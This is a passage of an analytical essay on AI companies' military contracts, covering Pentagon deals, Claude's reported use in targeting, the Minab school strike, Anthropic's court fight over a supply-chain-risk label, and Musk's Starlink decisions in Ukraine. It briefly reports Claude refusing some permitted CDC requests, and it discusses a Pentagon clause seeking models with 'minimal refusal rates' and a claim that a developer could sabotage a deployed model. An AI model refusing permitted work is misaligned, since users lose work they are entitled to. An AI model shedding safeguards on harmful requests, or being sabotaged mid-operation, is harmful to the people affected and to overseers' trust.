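The $200 million ceiling is much larger than the sums paid. A few weeks into the Iran war, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's award, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Even the full amount would be minor for companies of this size, so quick money is a poor explanation for why their leaders signed. They may have hoped for bigger contracts later or for influence over officials, or believed in the work.

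### What the companies promised the Pentagon

Outsiders knew little about the terms until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site had obtained by suing the government. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

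Each company had also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on where the technology was going and take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced. Google was to report on how America's adversaries use AI. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would improve the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

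Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, since firms that now rule out autonomous weapons had agreed to work on autonomous systems. This criticism is only partly fair, because an autonomous system can be an unarmed surveillance drone or a supply truck, and the redactions hide which kind the Pentagon meant. But the contracts show that the companies' engineers were to help the military adapt their models to its needs, which is a closer relationship than selling it chatbot subscriptions.

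The most disputed page concerns OpenAI. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an updated contract, P00003, included a clause seeking models with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train their models to refuse some requests. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes that OpenAI's public chatbot won't help select targets for a strike, so any military that wants help with targeting needs a model that refuses less. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards.

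OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, but that OpenAI rejected it and the final contract doesn't contain it. However, a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted version P00003 that day. Biddle adds that the request was for final contracts only and that none of the released pages is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon has since said that the phrase isn't in any active contract.

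In both accounts, the Pentagon wanted such a model, and only whether OpenAI agreed is in doubt. The signed document and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did. But agencies do release drafts by mistake, and such a specific denial would be risky if false, because the full contract may still come out. (The news site sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles in training.) OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the contract, if the Pentagon allowed it.

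### What OpenAI's 2026 agreement permits

OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026 to put its models on the military's classified networks, just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits. The next day, OpenAI published some of the agreement's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The agreement lets the military use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it also protects three "red lines", but the published clauses are narrower than those.

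| OpenAI's red line | What the published clauses prohibit | Does this go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information; since March 2, any intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Originally hardly at all; the addition probably does |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No |
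| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking decisions that existing rules reserve for a human | No |

The weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, mainly a January 2023 directive. It requires testing, senior review of many systems and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. If such a weapon passed review, the clause alone would not stop the military from using OpenAI's model to direct it.

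OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. The published wording only partly supports this. The testing requirement includes the directive's date, but the passage on human control refers to law, regulation and department policy without a date.

The surveillance terms are better. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had searched such data without a warrant. After criticism of the first version, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on March 2 that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. This restricts a practice the government has treated as legal, but it covers only intentional surveillance and opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws",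 which a government lawyer might use to narrow it.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. Poulson points out that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, which shares its commander with the NSA. The contract was for training staff to use AI, and Cyber Command is legally separate from the NSA, so the statement may be accurate. But it could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI did not work with military hackers.

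OpenAI's agreement adds technical safeguards that no law requires. The models run only in data centers, never on a drone or other device. OpenAI keeps its own filters on requests and answers, and employees with security clearances monitor the system. OpenAI could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so running the models only in data centers rules such weapons out. That is true of a drone that loses radio contact, but a drone that stays connected could receive its targets from a model in a data center.

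The value of these safeguards depends on what OpenAI would do in a dispute, and outsiders can't tell. The government completely redacted the section of the February 27 amendment headed "System Oversight". According to The Intercept, another passage allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars. Those engineers could notice misuse, but they would also be there to make the system work.

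Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Amodei dismissed it in a leaked memo as "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. He was a competitor who had just lost the same customer, and his 80% wasn't a measurement, but he was right that the published clauses mostly restate what the Pentagon already had to do. They also allow the use most likely to kill people soon, which is an officer asking the model which buildings to bomb, as long as a person approves the strike.

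### Google, xAI and developers abroad

Google and xAI also made agreements for classified networks after Anthropic's refusal. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The announcement referred to "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Several of the companies said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Without seeing the contracts, nobody can check whether those statements bind the Pentagon.

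The documents that The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. This evidence is limited because the government had not yet released either company's contract for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear. xAI had no well-known weapons pledge, but Google signed a contract for warfighting prototypes within six months of deleting its own.

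The French developer Mistral has worked openly with armed forces and their suppliers. It announced a partnership with the German drone maker Helsing in February 2025. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models, which run on computers that France controls.

Chinese developers don't advertise such work. A senior State Department official told reporters in June 2025 that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but gave no public proof. The state arms maker Norinco has shown a military vehicle that reportedly runs on a DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so Norinco didn't need the company's help or consent, and the vehicle isn't evidence of what DeepSeek's leaders want.

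American developers have the same problem. C4ISRNET, the trade outlet that ran Albon's article, published a report in July 2026 that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defense systems, even though both companies bar customers in China. A model can therefore help the army of a government that its maker considers an adversary.

### How Maven works and where people decide

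Project Maven's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which may now have about 80,000 users. It gathers data from sources such as satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. Image-recognition models, which are more specialized than chatbots, search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. An operator can then select a target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles available to hit it by time, distance and fuel. The operator chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

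Palantir connects a language model to this system through a separate layer of software. Users type questions about their documents or the sensor findings and get answers in plain language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help interpret an adversary's intent and suggest courses of action. Claude has filled this role so far because a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024 made Anthropic the first frontier developer on classified networks. A model used this way can influence which targets officers consider, even if it doesn't draw up a list.

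By design, then, people check the labels, choose the target and order the strike, so the Maven Smart System is not a fully autonomous weapon. How carefully they do these things is another matter. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the software matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, says that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If the software had removed all of the collecting and nothing else, the remaining analysis would still need

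0.03 × 2,000 = 60 people

and the new cell had a third of that number. The two cells aren't strictly comparable and Cukor was speaking loosely, but the figures suggest that software also took over some of the judgment, or that people spent less time on it. CSIS nevertheless concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor. The war in Iran gives reason to doubt this.

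### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela's defense ministry said 83 people died, according to a Guardian article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. On February 13, the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the Defense Department declined to comment.

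The operation reportedly included AI-enabled targeting, but Claude's role is unclear. It could have done anything from summarizing documents to helping choose what to bomb. Anthropic's public rules forbid using Claude for violence, though the company can adjust its rules for government customers. According to ForkLog's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, an Anthropic employee asked a colleague at Palantir after the raid how Claude had been used. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had discussed specific missions with partners. If the employee did ask, at least some people at Anthropic didn't know what Claude had done.

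### The war against Iran

More is on record about Iran, where the United States and Israel began their campaign on February 28. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of data and that humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although planners had worked on the target lists beforehand.

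Accounts of Claude's exact role come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other things. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up target lists. According to Futurism's summary of a New York Times report, the newspaper's sources said that Claude works with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. These accounts can all be true, because an officer may turn a point of interest into a target. The source close to Anthropic had an obvious reason to distinguish Claude's work from drawing up target lists.

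OpenAI's models were probably not used in the opening strikes. The company signed its agreement only the day before, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research, said in the spring that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. By March 11 a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch said in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime.

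The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted buildings a year later. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 in a separate system, but the main targeting database continued to list the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* takes these details from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which relied on more than two dozen current and former officials.

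Those officials also blamed the way people used AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so for the school. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but before the attack on Iran the staff did much of that work in minutes with Maven's help, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven for rechecking old intelligence, which suggests that Maven had lacked a check the staff were relying on.

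A CNN report from July is hard to reconcile with this account. Three sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The alerts may have been in a program other than Maven, or only some officers may have seen them. The two accounts give different weight to misplaced trust in software and to haste. In both, people were trying to approve a very large number of targets very fast, and AI made that pace possible.

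No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error, and officials told the New York Times much the same. That explanation is too simple if the people responsible erred partly because they trusted a machine. It also remains unknown whether Claude processed anything about the school, whether any program raised the site's priority, and what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen.

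The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. An independent team gave Central Command its findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. The investigation was officially still going on in October, but anonymous sources said in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections at the earliest.

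### Willing suppliers with little control

Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school. This is believable because the operation was classified and Palantir was the intermediary between Anthropic and the officers. A company head who signs such a contract may never learn which attacks the military used his model for.

The contracts are therefore good evidence that the companies' leaders are willing to have their AI used in war, but the strikes are poor evidence of what those leaders intended. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Pichai each run a company that agreed to build AI for warfighting. Amodei set the strictest known limits, but he was also the first of the four to put a model on classified networks, and his limits did not rule out targeting with a human in charge. It is reasonable to conclude that all four accept that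 their models may help soldiers kill people. None of them is known to have asked for a particular war or target.

The company heads' lack of control doesn't excuse them entirely, because they signed knowing that they would not see most uses. Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data, a source close to Anthropic says that Claude didn't make the lists, and the Pentagon has not published its findings, so each party can leave the blame with another. OpenAI's plan to place its own engineers with the military might help its leaders learn more about these uses, but they would then find it harder to claim that they didn't know.

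If the Pentagon's report shows that Claude had a part in the Minab strike, outsiders will still learn little about what Amodei intended in February. His response will be better evidence, because he will know what the system helped to do when he decides whether to keep supplying it.

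## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic never publicly objected to Claude's use in Venezuela or Iran. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, two uses that had not yet happened as far as outsiders know. Anthropic refused to permit either, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work. No other frontier developer has visibly put so much revenue at risk over a limit on military use, so the case is the best available test of whether developers are sincere about such limits.

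### What Anthropic refused and what it allowed

The military's version of Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited both uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two sides mostly agreed on the history that Judge Rita Lin set out in the order. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the contract of July 2025. But Anthropic couldn't see what officers asked Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

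In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

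Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that AI could assemble a full picture of anyone's life from scattered records that agencies can already buy, and that lawmakers had not foreseen this.

His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist yet. But he thought such weapons might prove critical for national defense, and he offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, which the Pentagon did not accept.

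Anthropic still allowed many military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. Amodei supported foreign intelligence work and called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to democracy. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and neither limit prohibited strikes like the one in Minab, as long as a person approved them.

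### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

From December to early March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses by email. Lin found these messages respectful throughout. In public, Hegseth said the Pentagon wouldn't use models that "won't allow you to fight wars", while Amodei argued for firm limits in his January essay and a February interview with the New York Times.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out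 that the first threat treated his company as a danger and the second treated its product as essential.

He answered on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the request. He said Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch to another supplier without disrupting operations if it preferred one.

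At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI the same day. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Amodei said the government had never before applied the designation to an American company.

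The negotiations continued even then. On March 4 Michael told Amodei in an email that "we are very close here". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. Michael's only remaining demand was to change "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with" in a clause on bulk collection of data. The change might matter, since the old phrase seems to require that a law allow the collection, and the new one only that no law forbid it. But the disagreement was small given that the two sides had told the public that American lives or democratic values were at stake.

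### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should control how the military uses AI. Americans elect the president who commands their armed forces and the Congress that writes the surveillance laws, but they didn't elect Amodei. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it, whereas a company that imposes a stricter rule by contract makes policy for the whole country without answering to voters. The next supplier might have worse values, and might forbid the use of its model against a country where it hopes to sell. Hegseth put this crudely when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but the principle is sound. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company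 may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects that officers can't rely on a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses of something they need in battle.

The Pentagon also denied wanting either use. If that was true, it lost little by accepting the limits, as it had done for over a year. But it had a better reason to refuse them, because nobody can define the two uses precisely. A missile defense system may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, and an analyst following a foreign spy will collect some Americans' messages. An officer who isn't sure whether the contract's limits apply in such a case has to stop and ask.

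Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it ever needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin describes the same remark as an offer to permit exceptions. Both descriptions can be right. The remark is the Pentagon's best evidence, because a supplier who grants exceptions during an emergency has a say in the operation.

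Michael's other example, an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about what was reportedly the Maduro operation, is weaker. He named nothing that Anthropic had done to stop its AI from being used in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The Pentagon also worried about the model itself, because nobody can list in advance everything it will refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle could get people killed before anyone fixed it. The fear is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than the others.

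Michael's memorandum of March 2 went further and claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim, because Anthropic can't access a model once it is running on the military's systems, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. But a company willing to do that could do it after signing any contract, so this fear is no reason to punish a company for refusing to sign.

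All this gives the Pentagon good reason to buy AI elsewhere, which Amodei called its prerogative, but much less reason to treat Anthropic as a threat to national security.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the sanctions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The statute before her, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that Congress had meant covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary.

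She also concluded, mostly from the timing of events, that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment after Hegseth had announced the result. The regulations give that task to a different under secretary, and Michael was himself negotiating the contract. Nobody had recorded any discussion of milder measures. By April the White House was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model for cyberdefense, and the NSA had reportedly begun to use it.

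Lin therefore found that the government had violated the statute, Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing. Government lawyers didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and conceded that he had no legal authority to impose it. Lin made her injunction permanent and refused to delay it, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

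In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute, Section 4713, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. They read the statute as covering what a supplier does to its product, whatever the reason. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", RedState reports.

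Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

| | California, Section 3252 | Washington, Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
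| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a hearing | Before the sanctions | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, with one dissent |

The wording of the statutes explains why Anthropic could count as a risk under one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. They disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. The appeals judges reviewed only the decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, which can look like ordinary contracting. Lin also reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on outside business, which look much more like punishment.

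The appeals court's account has some support, since Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation for years but the government acted only after he refused its terms. Lin's account is more convincing, though, because a customer who merely dislikes a contract term buys from someone else and doesn't denounce the supplier for "arrogance" and "betrayal". Neither court found that Anthropic intended to harm the armed forces.

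Hegseth celebrated the appeals court's decision as confirmation that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk. In practice, the decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as binding.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The America First Policy Institute opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. The government filed its opposition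 on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

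### What the refusal cost and what it brought in

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full sanctions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. A company seeking an injunction has an incentive to estimate high, but Lin noted that the government offered no evidence against the figures. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

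Most of the feared loss has probably not occurred, because Lin suspended the sanctions within a month. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation, it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. That weekend Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. This support must have helped Anthropic keep and attract engineers, but nobody outside the company can say how many. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's growing revenue showed the label had done no harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because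 her injunction had lifted the sanctions by then. The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November, but the listing doesn't show how much the company would be worth if the dispute hadn't happened.

As evidence of sincerity, the actual loss matters less than the loss Amodei expected on February 26, when he knew of Hegseth's threats but not how the courts would rule. Imagine an executive in his place who cared only about revenue. Suppose that refusing would certainly cost him the whole $200 million contract, and that blacklisting would cost another $2 billion, a low reading of "multiple billions". If he gave the threat a 10% chance of being carried out, he would refuse only if he expected the publicity to bring in at least

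$0.2 billion + 0.1 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion

which is what about 1.7 million people would pay in a year for a subscription at $20 a month. At a 90% chance he would need $2 billion, or about 8.3 million subscribers. So a cynic who thought Hegseth was bluffing might have refused for the publicity, but one who believed him almost certainly would not. Amodei had reason to doubt the threats, since they contradicted each other and the label was unprecedented for an American company. But the defense secretary had made them to his face, with a deadline three days away.

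Giving in would also have hurt Anthropic. It had recruited people by promising to put safety first, and it told the court that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. Some of its staff would probably have left. An insincere leader might have refused for the same reasons, so the refusal is weaker evidence of Amodei's character. It still helps predict his conduct, because he would risk losing staff if he gave in next time, at least while they care about the issue.

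In the opening section's example, a sincere leader was 10 times as likely as an insincere one to give up a contract, or only 2.5 times as likely if there were other reasons to give it up. For Amodei's refusal, a ratio of about 4 seems fair. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance he was sincere should then raise it to about 50%. The ratio is a judgment, but a large change is justified because most of the evidence on other company heads is statements they could make without giving anything up.

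The result applies only to these two limits, and the one on weapons may not last. If Anthropic decides that Claude is reliable enough and that proper oversight exists, it could supply fully autonomous weapons without contradicting anything Amodei wrote in February.

### How others judged Anthropic's motives

Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "corporate virtue-signaling" and also an attempt to take control of military decisions. These explanations don't fit together well, since a display is different from a serious bid for power. Michael's memorandum made a charge similar to the first, accusing the company of using the negotiations for public relations.

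The publicity helped Anthropic but also brought on the sanctions, and a company that wanted only good press could have stopped at the January essay. The remark about calling for exceptions gives some support to the charge of seeking power. But Amodei offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he promised to keep supplying it at nominal cost during the transition, when someone who wanted leverage over the armed forces would have threatened to withdraw it.

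The leaked memo that Amodei sent his staff on February 27 is useful because he wrote it for people who already agreed with him. He blamed the government's hostility on Anthropic's failure to support Trump, its advocacy of regulation and its refusal to give up the limits. When the memo came out, he apologized for the tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The memo is angry and unfair in places, but nothing in it suggests that he was insincere about the limits.

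OpenAI said the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while taking on the classified work Anthropic was losing. Some conservatives also rejected the official account. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, published after the April ruling, called the label "plain old bullying" and said nobody seriously expected sabotage. The government's conduct supports this view, because its agencies were seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos within weeks of declaring the company a danger.

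The sanctions also affect how outsiders should judge the leaders of other AI companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. An executive who refuses a military use today knows what happened to Anthropic, so a new refusal would be stronger evidence of sincerity than Amodei's was. Agreement is now harder to interpret, because an executive who signs an "any lawful use" clause may approve of every such use or may only fear being labeled as Anthropic was.

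## Starlink in Ukraine: an owner's decisions during a war

In September 2022, Elon Musk reportedly ordered engineers to cut off part of Starlink, his satellite internet service, during an offensive by Ukraine's army. Musk also controls the AI developer xAI, and no other head of a frontier developer is known to have intervened in a battle. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might similarly disable Claude during an operation, but it could not point to a case in which Anthropic had done so.

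SpaceX runs Starlink and owns xAI. Its outside shareholders don't seem to restrain Musk in the war. The Counteroffensive's *Who profits while Elon shuts down Starlink?* identified ten large institutional investors in SpaceX that call themselves responsible investors, and none had publicly reacted to the Starlink restrictions that Ukraine reported in the fall of 2026.

Musk activated Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, within 10 hours of a minister's request on Twitter. By April 2025, Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, about half of them from Poland, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Ukrainian troops used the terminals to talk to commanders, aim artillery and fly drones.

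### The request for coverage near Crimea

In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The drones relied on Starlink. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk feared a disaster for the world and "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometers of the coast. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore, according to passages from the biography that Snopes (2023) quotes.

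TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reports Musk's objection that the area had never had coverage and that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything". Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk did not enable it when they asked him to for the attack. Isaacson had also believed that Musk made this policy on the night of the attack. KTVZ quotes Isaacson's explanation that Musk "now says" he only reaffirmed an existing policy that night.

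The correction therefore relies on Musk, who had a stake in it, though the original story also came from conversations with him. It is also not quite clear what SpaceX had done beforehand. The Washington Post, which had printed an excerpt from the book, said in its correction that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near Crimea (quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*), whereas Musk says it was never active.

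Isaacson says Musk withheld coverage because he believed enabling it would cause a major war, according to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*. Musk has also said that American sanctions on Russia kept Starlink off in Crimea and that he would have needed the State Department's permission to turn it on. He repeated this at the New York Times DealBook Summit in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Musk Explained Why He Is Restricting Ukraine's Use of Starlink* (2026). Both reasons can be true, but if the law left him no choice, his fear of war did not determine the outcome. The accounts agree that Ukraine asked for coverage, Musk did not provide it and the attack failed.

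### The reported shutdown near Kherson

The July 2025 Reuters investigation describes a different event, around September 30, 2022, when Ukrainian forces were retaking the southern region of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior Starlink engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson and part of Donetsk. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of them. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

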